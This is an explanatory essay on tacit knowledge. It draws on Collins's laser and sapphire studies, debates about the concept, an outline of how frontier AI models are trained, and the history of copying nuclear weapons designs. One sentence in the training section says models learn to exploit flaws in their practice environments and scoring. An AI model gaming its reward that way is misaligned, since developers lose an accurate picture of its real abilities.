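# Tacit knowledge and the limits of copying frontier AI engineering

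## What tacit knowledge is, and what a frontier training run consists of

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, symbols, diagrams or code, and that perhaps nobody could. People usually pick it up through personal contact or shared work. Explicit knowledge has been written down, so a stranger can store it, pass it on and use it without meeting the author. Know-how covers both kinds and means everything a team needs to make something work in practice. Sociologists and historians of technology use the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge to explain why people so often fail when they follow someone else's published recipe. The distinction now also matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They publish part of what they know and keep the rest private, and outsiders can only guess how much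 of the private part could be written down.

### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s, laboratories around the world were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge through the gas, but the current tends to collapse into an arc except at very low pressures. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by sending the discharge across the laser's axis, which kept the voltage manageable, and by making each pulse too short for an arc to build. The laboratory had a device running early in 1968, but the design stayed secret for two years. In early 1970, when nobody else had got much above half an atmosphere, the laboratory announced the Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure CO₂ laser, or TEA laser.

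In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath, followed attempts to copy the TEA laser. He found five university departments and two government laboratories in Britain that had built one or were building one in the summer of 1971. He interviewed people at each, and later at the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. He gave all the laboratories false names, calling the Canadian inventors "Origin" and the most advanced British laboratory, which did defence research, "Grimbledon".

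The TEA laser looked easy to copy. Equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, several of the lasers fitted into one room, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell when a laser worked. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam from a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

Even so, nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Respondents described two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. Those who succeeded had contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or sending someone to work there. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, four of which involved someone moving temporarily. One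 visit was often not enough, and people who failed after returning home phoned or visited again. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but they could not get it to work or explain why, and gave up. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins added that scientists could not tell whether they had the expertise until they tried to build the laser, and that similar relationships between teacher and learner sometimes passed on the expertise and sometimes did not.

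The laser draws its pulse from a big, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench and run a wire from it up to the top electrode. The laser would then fail to lase because the wire was too long. A longer wire has more inductance, which means that it resists sudden changes in current more strongly. Someone who had visited a working laser had seen a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built a frame as well. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how long a wire should be.

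Collins's 1974 paper also describes the opposite case, in which the written information overstated a requirement. One version of the laser needed electrodes with a particular curved shape, and the source laboratory supplied equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make and, by Collins's estimate, lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another had filed the shape roughly from templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The copiers needed to know that the stated accuracy was unnecessary, which is hard to learn from a document that lists it as a requirement.

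Some of this knowledge was deliberately withheld rather than tacit. Collins reports that the early articles were little more than claims to priority, and a member of Origin told him that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Visitors saw only part of an apparatus. Several scientists had a policy of answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask learned little. The university laboratories were the most secretive because they feared one another, while Grimbledon, which had no British rival, helped nearly everybody. When Collins told the universities who else was working on the laser, they arranged no new contacts.

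The documents also improved. By the time Collins wrote, one article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the tool that cut the electrodes. An American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins's paper went to press before anyone knew the result.

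Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins says he picked a field unusually well suited to his argument because it was new, experimental and full of visible hardware. He also allows that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with the more advanced version. The study is therefore good evidence of how copying went early on among competitors, but weaker evidence that it could not have gone any other way.

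### Sapphire in Moscow and Glasgow

A later case of Collins's has better numbers, and in it the people who had the skill were eventually willing to teach it. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a measurement that a group under Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had been reporting for about twenty years. The quantity is the quality factor, or Q, of a sapphire crystal, which expresses how slowly the crystal stops ringing after something sets it vibrating. In the standard definition Q = πfτ, where f is the frequency of the ringing and τ is the time in which its amplitude falls to about 37% of the starting value. Moscow claimed values up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the small samples, that means the ringing takes about 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude. (Collins's paper mentions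 ringdown times of tens of years, which looks like a slip, perhaps from reading Q as a number of seconds.)

Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of the material that rang longest, because such mirrors add less noise at the frequencies they care about. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow therefore tried to repeat the Moscow result. Until the summer of 1999, none got above about 5 × 10⁷, an eighth of the Moscow figure.

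The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps the air out of the chamber. The experimenter then sets the crystal ringing with an electric field, switches the field off and uses a laser to track how the vibration dies away. The procedure is harder than it sounds because energy also leaks out through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and every leak makes the crystal seem worse than it is.

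In the summer of 1998, after a series of failures, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Shortly afterwards one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left behind a piece of Russian sapphire, which the Glasgow team tried in twenty different suspensions over three weeks without getting a reading above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

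Collins remarks that in parapsychology, a sequence like that would come close to disproving the claim. The Glasgow team went on believing it, partly for physical reasons. A Q of 4 × 10⁸ broke no known law. Mistakes in this experiment almost always lower the reading, because a crystal rarely picks up energy by accident at exactly its own frequency. A high value was therefore hard to get by error, though very easy to fake. The remaining question was whether the Russians were competent and honest, and Western scientists had mixed evidence on both. They suspected that Moscow had special crystals from military work, and the Russians did nothing to clear this up. The American experimentalist Robert Dicke had also once disagreed with Braginsky in public over an unrelated result. A week of working side by side convinced the Glasgow team. Their leader told Collins that when Checkhov said a certain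 change would make things worse, they made the change and things got worse.

Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. The group spent ninety hours in the laboratory in one week, and in mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West. A sample of American-grown sapphire gave a similar figure, which showed that the high Q was not unique to Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

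Trust in a result affects whether people who fail to reproduce it keep trying or conclude that it is wrong. A physicist who used to build helium–neon lasers told Collins that aligning them took so much patience that nobody would believe in the laser without having been told about it: "Once you know it will go you can do it." Collins proposes that papers should report how hard a measurement was, including how many months and attempts the first success took and how many attempts it still takes. He concedes that under present conventions this would look like weakness.

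Groups could also reach a high Q without personal contact. An American group had achieved high values in glass by an entirely different method, and in July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported that it had replicated the Russian result on its own, using a tungsten wire as the support. Any argument that tacit knowledge locks competitors out has to account for the Australian result, although it came after some twenty years of reports from Moscow.

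### Knowing more than one can tell

The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named the general idea before Collins began his fieldwork. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes Polanyi's starting point, that "we can know more than we can tell", and gives his example that most people can pick out a face they know among a thousand others but cannot say how they do it. Similarly, the laser builders could make the laser work but could not have listed what made it work.

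The "can" in Polanyi's sentence is ambiguous, since it could mean that a person cannot tell everything today or that nobody could ever tell it. The 2001 definition that Collins uses covers both. It defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not passed on, or cannot pass on, in formulae, diagrams, descriptions and instructions. Collins then distinguishes five reasons why something might be passed on only by personal contact.

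Concealed knowledge is the simplest of the five categories. An expert keeps a trick of the trade secret, or a journal has no space for it. One of the laser scientists visited a laboratory that showed him roughly what its apparatus looked like but would not show him how it managed to damage mirrors. Collins does not find this category philosophically interesting, though it may be the most interesting one commercially.

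Another problem is mismatched salience. A new experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and the expert and the learner worry about different ones, so the expert does not think to mention something that the learner does not think to ask about. The Glasgow team had been pumping their chamber down for two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov took half that time, accepted a worse vacuum, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement, which let him fit in far more attempts. He also hung his crystals on a very short thread, which is less likely to vibrate in sympathy with the crystal and drain its energy. Glasgow had used the length that a real detector would need. The Moscow group's book contained a drawing of a crystal on a short thread, but readers could easily have taken it for a schematic.

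Ostensive knowledge is what a person can point at, demonstrate or feel but cannot put into words precisely enough. One example is how much grease to put on the thread. The crystal wobbled if there was too much, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. The Moscow book mentions pork fat, but there are no words for the right amount. A Glasgow experimenter judged it by eye, from the band of grease that a thicker thread had left on the crystal, and could tell Collins after a slightly disappointing run that there had probably not been quite enough. Checkhov's other method was to draw the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team adopted this method, found by trial and error that only some of them had suitable skin, and began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread.

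Unrecognised knowledge is knowledge that even the expert doesn't realise is important. Early TEA laser builders copied the short top lead from machines they had seen without knowing why it was short. In an earlier version of the sapphire paper, Collins (2000) cites Stradivarius, who passed on to his apprentices a varnish whose importance, according to Collins, people had only just recognised.

Collins calls the fifth kind uncognised, or perhaps uncognisable, knowledge. For example, people speak their native language in well-formed phrases without knowing how they do it, and learners acquire the ability only through long immersion and unconscious imitation. Collins leaves open the disputed question of whether science will one day fully explain such abilities. He found no case of this kind of knowledge passing between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because both already spoke the language of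 physics.

That absence matters because, in the best-documented case in this literature, everything that passed between the two teams looks like something a determined person could eventually have written down. Someone could have weighed the grease, but nobody did, because nobody in Glasgow knew it mattered until the crystal rang properly. The twenty years passed because people didn't know which of a hundred details to write down, which is a different obstacle from a skill that can't be put into words.

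### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins later classified tacit knowledge by how strongly it resists being made explicit, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Taber (2013) reviews the scheme in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge, the weak form, is unwritten because of how people deal with one another, and they could write it down with a little more effort. Concealment, mismatched salience and the drawing that readers took for a schematic all fall into this category. Somatic tacit knowledge, the medium form, comes from the nature of the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge, the strong form, is knowing how to act properly in a social setting, where the same remark or gesture can mean quite different things. Collins locates this knowledge in society.

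Riding a bicycle is the usual example of somatic tacit knowledge. Polanyi worked out that a rider moving at speed v and tipping to one side by an angle α must steer towards that side along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. The curve must be much gentler at a higher speed and tighter at a bigger tilt. Although this rule is explicit, no human can compute fast enough to ride by it. Collins observes that a robot might, and concludes that this part of cycling is not quite so tacit after all.

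Thornton thinks this is wrong, because a machine somewhere else shouldn't change what kind of knowledge a cyclist has. In his view, Collins has shifted from describing what people know to describing the task itself, and is no longer talking about knowledge. He makes the same objection to the laser example. If nobody knew that the short lead mattered, it was a by-product of copying, and it is odd to say that anyone knew it mattered, even tacitly.

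The objection seems right as philosophy, but it changes little for somebody trying to copy a laser. The lead still has to be short, and the learner still gets it right by copying a working machine rather than following the diagram. The distinction does show, usefully, that an organisation can have a working arrangement that no one in it understands, so copying the arrangement is a separate achievement from understanding it.

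Taber argues that relational knowledge is not really tacit. If an expert knows something and simply hasn't said it, the knowledge is explicit for the expert, and everyone else is just ignorant of it, so calling it tacit adds nothing. He also doubts that collective knowledge must stay tacit, because if people detect cues that tell them what a situation requires, someone could in principle describe those cues and program them into a machine. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, rejects the collective category for different reasons. He thinks it rests on mistaking a logical claim about what understanding requires for a factual claim about groups, and that a fully social account of how people come to understand each other explains the same abilities. Pinch (2013) questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them.

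None of these critics denies that the laser builders needed visits. They dispute how much of the missing knowledge is of a deep kind that could never be written down. Taber's interloper is worth including for anyone who cares about rivals catching up, because unwritten knowledge slows a copier down whether or not a philosopher would call it tacit. The deeper kinds matter more to whether the delay can shrink to nothing in the long run.

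### How a difficult procedure becomes routine

Most crafts of this sort become routine eventually, and Collins gives four ways this happens. First, people work together, and what one side never thought to mention becomes obvious to both. Second, the science advances, and people recognise knowledge they had been using unawares and can write it into the instructions. Once laser builders understood inductance, one sentence about the lead could replace a visit. Third, a skill can spread through a whole community by contact while remaining tacit, as when students and visiting fellows take it from bench to bench and nobody writes anything down. Fourth, someone may package the whole procedure in a "turnkey" device that takes no skill to use.

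The TEA laser became a commercial product quite early, when two Canadian firms bought rights to versions of it and began manufacturing. By the time of the 1974 paper, only one British laboratory had bought a laser from them, and it did so after failing to build its own. The manufacturers had themselves needed more than a patent, so the inventing laboratories also gave them engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy.

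Codification means turning tacit knowledge into documents, code, tests or machines that others can use. These examples suggest that it has two quite different results. A laboratory that reads about inductance can build a laser, repair it and change the design, while one that buys a laser can only use it. The bought laser is a black box, a machine that does a once skilled task for people who need not understand it. Neither laboratory depends on visits to Origin any more, but only the one that can build its own laser could carry on if the manufacturer closed.

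According to Collins, researchers have found tacit knowledge at work in biological procedures, veterinary surgery and the design of nuclear weapons, where failing to copy has far greater consequences. Training a large AI model differs from all of these in a way that might seem decisive, because nearly everything happens inside computers, where copies are exact and nothing has to be done by hand.

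### What goes into a training run

A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has them can copy like any other file. Most frontier models are fundamentally language models. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, and in many models pieces of images or sound) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write an answer, it picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

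A team first gathers an enormous body of text, computer code and other material, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each kind the model will see and in what order. Increasingly, the material includes text written by other models. Two teams could start with nearly the same public web pages and finish with very different training sets.

Developers also have to design the model, which means deciding how many layers of computation it has, how wide those layers are, how information moves between positions in the sequence, and whether the model uses all of its weights for every token or only some of them. They also have to set how much data the training procedure processes between adjustments to the weights, how large each adjustment is, and how that size changes during the run.

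A full-sized run costs too much to repeat for every idea, so teams test their choices by training a series of much smaller models, measuring the error of each, and extrapolating the trend to larger ones. Over a wide range, the error tends to follow a curve of the form L = E + aC^(−b), where L is the error, C is the amount of computation, and the team estimates E, a and b from the small runs. A change that lowers the curve is worth adopting if the advantage holds at the larger scale. Some advantages don't, so a good part of the team's work is deciding which small results to trust.

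Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage. The model works through the prepared data, guessing each next token, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the true token more probable. In symbols it lowers

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave it on the strength of everything before. When the model is certain and right the term is zero, and when it is confident and wrong the term is large. The formula fits on one line, and it has been public for a long time.

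The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet reliably do what a user asks. The later stages of training, called post-training, shape its behaviour. The team shows the model examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the procedure makes better-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people's preferences, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Frontier developers now put a great deal of effort into this stage because it turns a language model into an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. Each kind of task needs its own practice environment and scoring, and the model will learn to exploit flaws in both.

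All of this runs on training infrastructure: the chips, the network between them, the software that divides one computation among thousands of machines, and the procedures for monitoring and recovery. Hardware fails often in a run of that size, so the software regularly saves the state of the run, and the team can return to a saved state after a fault. Engineers also watch the measurements for signs of problems that don't stop the run.

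The team evaluates its models throughout, testing each small model, each saved state of the large one and each version after post-training on problems that should not have been in the training data. It uses the results to decide which changes to keep, so poor tests misdirect the rest of the work.

In an important respect, a training run is closer to the sapphire crystal than to the TEA laser, which either burned the wall or did nothing. Some mistakes wreck a run outright, but many others leave a working model that is a little worse than it might have been, just as a dry thread lowered the reading in Glasgow. The result doesn't show which of a hundred choices was to blame. A team that has never seen a better result may take its own for the limit of the method, but just knowing that a competitor has done better gives it a reason to keep looking.

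### What a rival can get hold of

Copying can begin from several kinds of material, and each brings a different part of the know-how with it.

| What the rival has | How it usually comes | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and technical reports | Publication | The method in outline, and proof that it works | Whatever the writers withheld, had no room for, or did not know was important |
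| Code | Open release, a leak, or an employee who takes it along | Exact procedures and settings | The reasons for the settings, and often the data and the machines they suit |
| Weights | Download of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), or theft | The finished model, ready to run or to train further | How to make the next one |
| Outputs | Ordinary use of the model | Examples for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that some abilities carry over | Abilities that the outputs do not display, and the way the first developer produced them |
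| People | Hiring | Judgement, memory of what failed, a sense of how hard things are | The colleagues, tools and computers they used to work with |

Model weights are a black box, like the Canadian laser that one laboratory bought. A company that downloads them has a working model at once but may learn little about how to train a successor. Hiring is the route most like Checkhov's week in Glasgow. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge reaches other developers by any of these routes without their paying its full cost. A frontier developer that wants to stay ahead has reason to worry about every route in the table.

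Two questions follow. The first is how much of frontier AI engineering exists only in the people, habits and machinery of the organisations that do it, and how long lacking that part holds back a competitor who has the papers, the code or even the weights. The second is how this know-how changes now that AI agents have begun to do some of the engineering. It may become easier to write down, harder for anyone to understand, or possible to copy without understanding.

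## What nuclear weapons programmes show about copying a known design

Several governments have built nuclear weapons after another government had already done so, and a few began with stolen or donated plans. They had far more money and urgency than Collins's laser builders, so their delays are harder to blame on lack of effort. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of these programmes that a team that already has the documents still has a great deal of work to do, because designing and making the weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as published physics. They also concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented".

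This went against the usual view. A group of prominent American defence scholars had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. By the late 1980s the general principles of nuclear weapons had appeared in an illustrated coffee-table book. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that explicit knowledge stored in so many places will survive almost anything. Skills are more fragile, because people lose them without practice and a later generation can't look them up.

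### Los Alamos

The physicists on the wartime American bomb project had excellent theory but no practical experience of building one. When the Los Alamos laboratory began work in spring 1943, its staff already had the basic idea and much of the nuclear physics. They could calculate that the weapon would be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical explosive. Some physicists expected the rest to be easy. Eugene Wigner warned his friend Edward Teller not to join, arguing that once factories had made enough plutonium, it would be obvious how to put a weapon together. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought the theoretical problems might need only "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones".

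Less than three years after the first staffing plans, Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff. Oppenheimer's figure of six is not quite a fair comparison, because he was counting only theorists. The autumn 1942 plan for the whole laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. The laboratory also grew partly because it took on purifying plutonium, which the plan had left to others. Even so, the people who knew the theory best had badly underestimated the rest of the work.

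Most of the surprises were practical. The physicists had expected to get one major component from the armed forces, but nothing suitable existed and they had to do most of the design themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists who were good at handling tiny samples. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from a reactor behaved differently from the specks they had been studying, so they had to abandon the plutonium weapon they had planned, and someone had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning. The replacement depended on fluid dynamics, which most of them did not know well, and their first work on it was too formal and mathematical. By one account, most of the simple physical intuitions came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist.

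MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the missing knowledge might have been explicit knowledge from other disciplines, such as metallurgy and engineering. They think the history suggests it was tacit, but this conclusion is tentative because historians of the project had not been looking for tacit knowledge. Taylor's contribution could support either reading, because he brought a feel for the subject that the others lacked but conveyed much of it by talking.

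### What the designers said about their work

By the late 1980s, computers had taken over the calculations that groups of women had done on mechanical calculators during the war. This could have made most of the tacit knowledge unnecessary. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, mostly between 1989 and 1991. They had no security clearance and discussed only unclassified matters, so they asked how people designed weapons but not about any particular weapon.

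The weapons designers relied on simulation programs, called codes, of between 100,000 and a million lines each. Although the physics in the codes was well established, the designers did not think they could predict an explosion from first principles. One said that nobody could write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. Another source estimated that the codes explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%.

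To make up for this, the laboratories adjusted the codes using nuclear test results. Nobody used a new code until it reproduced earlier results, and designers thought a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield was pretty good. But a good match didn't prove the code was right. A test mostly measured the sum of what happened over a very short time, and several different models could give the same sum. Sometimes nobody knew why a code gave the right answer.

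Designers therefore had to decide when to believe the code. They called this ability judgement, and said it came from years of comparing simulations with tests and with what the factories could make. A new designer with a background in the right physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One man tried to set out this knowledge in a classified textbook but gave up because, he said, "It's too dynamic." Interviewees estimated that the United States had between fifty and seventy fully experienced designers, down from a peak of eighty in about 1976.

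Designers at the laboratories also exercised judgement as a group. Younger designers took their simulation results to senior ones for review, and many people criticised each design before it went into production. One designer told an anthropologist that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over how their proposals were received.

The factories depended on unwritten knowledge too. Specifications were never exact enough to guarantee an identical product, so workers learned to fill the gaps. For one process, they judged by eye whether a metal surface was clean, because none of the instruments they tried did as well. Parts often picked up small scratches, and it would have cost far too much to discard or fully test every one, so the factories asked the designers to decide whether each scratch mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore was handling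 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system.

There is reason to be suspicious of this testimony, because the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and the case for testing would collapse if the codes were good enough on their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. They add that the computer specialists might have gained from claiming that explicit knowledge was enough, but didn't claim it, and that some gave good reasons for thinking it wasn't.

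A second weakness, which seems more serious, is that almost all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons. The military wanted these as small and light as possible, and a slight change could ruin the result. One source said that in simpler weapons much of the physics is "quite forgiving". The interviews are therefore better evidence about improving a mature technology than about making a first, crude version. AI developers are in a somewhat similar position when they extrapolate from small training runs to one that is too expensive to repeat, but they have an advantage over the weapons designers because they can examine the finished model as often as they like.

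### Building from someone else's plans

If explicit knowledge were enough to build a bomb, a team with good drawings should need much less time than the team that drew them. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for the successful programmes, and the five best-documented are listed below.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Close contact with an earlier design team | Began by copying a known design |
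|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

The Soviet Union had plans for the American atomic bomb but not the people who had developed it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a fairly detailed description of the weapon. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received these documents in the second half of 1945. He and his colleagues had begun their own design but decided that copying the American one was safer. They tested the copy four years later, after slightly more time than the Americans had needed to invent the original.

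When Khariton requested seventy people to staff his laboratory, an official asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his people had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. They may have done some of this to check the information, since nobody building a weapon for Stalin would want to rely on a spy's papers without testing them. But they also had trouble with production, at which the scientists were amateurs, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer arrived to take charge of it.

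Britain should have had an easier time, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, in many different divisions. American law ended the collaboration in 1946 and the written records stayed in the United States, but the British wrote a working manual from memory. Fuchs was the most helpful, because spying had given him an outstanding recollection of what everyone had done and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers home.

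The group could list the weapon's components and explain how it worked. They were much less sure how to make the components, partly because none of them had seen every part of the work. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy, for example, was sketchy. In 1944, planners had expected a British atomic research establishment, including its reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of those staff worked on weapons.

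The British also failed to produce a copy. They had stricter standards than the Americans for what was safe to load onto an aircraft, so they changed the design in 1950, and they changed it again in 1951. In doing so they gave up part of the attraction of a copy, which was the "safe feeling" of making something that had already worked. People who copy a design often want something slightly different from the original, and even a small difference can reopen questions the inventors had settled.

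The Soviet Union helped China with reactors and with training thousands of nuclear engineers, but gave very little help with the weapon itself. The Chinese remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, two of the designers left behind shredded papers that the Chinese found legible and useful.

Pakistan is the closest case to a pure test of how much a design helps, though the evidence is poor. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a successfully tested weapon, and that Pakistan still took several years to master it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, adds that in 1982 China reportedly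 supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. If so, Pakistan had both the design and some of the material, yet according to Dennis they sped up its programme very little. Dennis makes clear that he is relying on press reports.

The uranium matters because the dates in the table cover both designing a bomb and producing its fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. Every country had to produce this material, and doing so was usually the larger and more expensive job. Britain was slower partly because it had less to spend on production, and partly because other government organisations would not release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore refuse to say how many months or years the design alone takes. It would be a mistake to apply these durations to AI in any case, because AI companies have generally caught up with one another much faster.

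Livermore escaped this problem because it could draw on the national stock of fissile material. It opened in September 1952 with access to all the relevant Los Alamos documents, although the two laboratories disliked each other and working together in person was not always easy. Its first two tests, in spring 1953, failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955. The failures partly reflect ambition, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos.

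Outside the United States, every country's first test seems to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against any strong claim that the knowledge is local to one laboratory. If the Soviet or Chinese teams had been missing something that only contact with Los Alamos could provide, at least one of them should have failed. They seem to have rebuilt the missing knowledge before they tested, at great expense. Lacking tacit knowledge delayed these countries, perhaps by years, but there is no recorded case of it stopping a government that had the money and didn't give up from building a bomb.

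### Iraq and bought equipment

All these programmes had to make equipment that later ones could buy. By 1990 a government could buy computers as fast as those the American laboratories had used in the early 1970s, along with relevant software, furnaces and measuring instruments. Such equipment can be used as a black box, which lets buyers benefit from its makers' skill without having to learn it. Perhaps programmes that no longer had to build everything by hand no longer needed tacit knowledge.

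Iraq is the best test of this, because international inspectors dismantled its programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The programme had high priority, plenty of money and a fairly large technical workforce. Its staff had searched the published literature thoroughly and bought much of what they needed from Western companies, but they still had to develop a good deal of the technology themselves. After about fifteen years they had produced at least five designs on paper, each better than the last, but no final practical one. Inspectors thought that the design the Iraqis were considering was dangerously easy to set off by accident. According to one assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, the programme's "nuclear Achilles heel" was a lack of skilled personnel.

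Iraq was also set back in 1981, when an Israeli air raid disabled the reactor from which it may have meant to get plutonium. It fell back on separating uranium, which is generally harder. Inspectors disagreed about how close it had come to success by 1991. Iraq's purchases did not make up for its shortage of skilled people, but nobody can say how much of the delay that shortage caused. Dennis notes that intelligence agencies had expected Iraq to start from where other countries had got to, but it went back to a uranium process that the Americans had used during the Second World War.

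*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had plenty of written information and all the materials they needed for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Many of the machines still went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to technicians who had left traces of sweat on the parts by handling them with bare hands. They found the problem without a visitor from a working plant, who might have spotted it on the first day, but they lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work.

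Carrigan also found that countries with successful weapons programmes almost never recruit foreigners for important work. They send their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often civilian ones, and bring them home. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for schemes to keep unemployed Soviet weapons scientists from selling their expertise. Many scientists did move to the West, but the feared exodus to countries such as Libya and North Korea never happened.

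This fits with what MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge against their own thesis, that much of the relevant skill exists outside weapons laboratories, in nuclear power stations and in ordinary military and industrial work. A country can learn most of these related skills even if its people have no access to foreign weapons designers. The phrase "no contact with an earlier programme" in the table therefore exaggerates how little the newcomers knew when they started.

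Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but will not necessarily stop. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower". His essay relies heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi for the older cases, so it does not independently support their account of them. But he also cites a 2011 report by international inspectors, and commentary on it, as evidence that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised skill. That would be an exception to Carrigan's rule.

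### Knowing that it can be done

Every country that developed nuclear weapons after the United States knew that they could work, which the Americans had not known. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child whose older brother can ride a bicycle. Watching him doesn't teach the child to ride, but it gives the child a good reason to try again after falling off a few times. A physicist told Collins much the same about aligning early lasers.

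Governments behaved as the comparison suggests. The Soviet Union had only a modest research effort until 1945, when the American bombs showed that building one was feasible and made it seem urgent. Many people in France had believed that only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain's test in 1952 weakened that belief. China's test in 1964 had the same effect in poorer countries.

Knowing that something works can also save a great deal of money. The Americans did not know which fissile material or general approach would succeed, so they pursued several at once. Once it was public that two materials had worked, a later programme could concentrate on one. The early Soviet project saved considerable resources this way, and its leaders could have learned that both materials worked from the official history that the American government published in 1945.

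Of the four countries known to have moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs after the United States, three did so faster than the Americans had. Doubts about feasibility had slowed the American work, and the later countries had no such doubts. MacKenzie and Spinardi also suspect that tacit knowledge matters less for the hydrogen stage, because their interviewees were more confident that they understood its physics. The two explanations are hard to separate, and both limit how large a barrier tacit knowledge could have been.

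### The Nth Country Experiment

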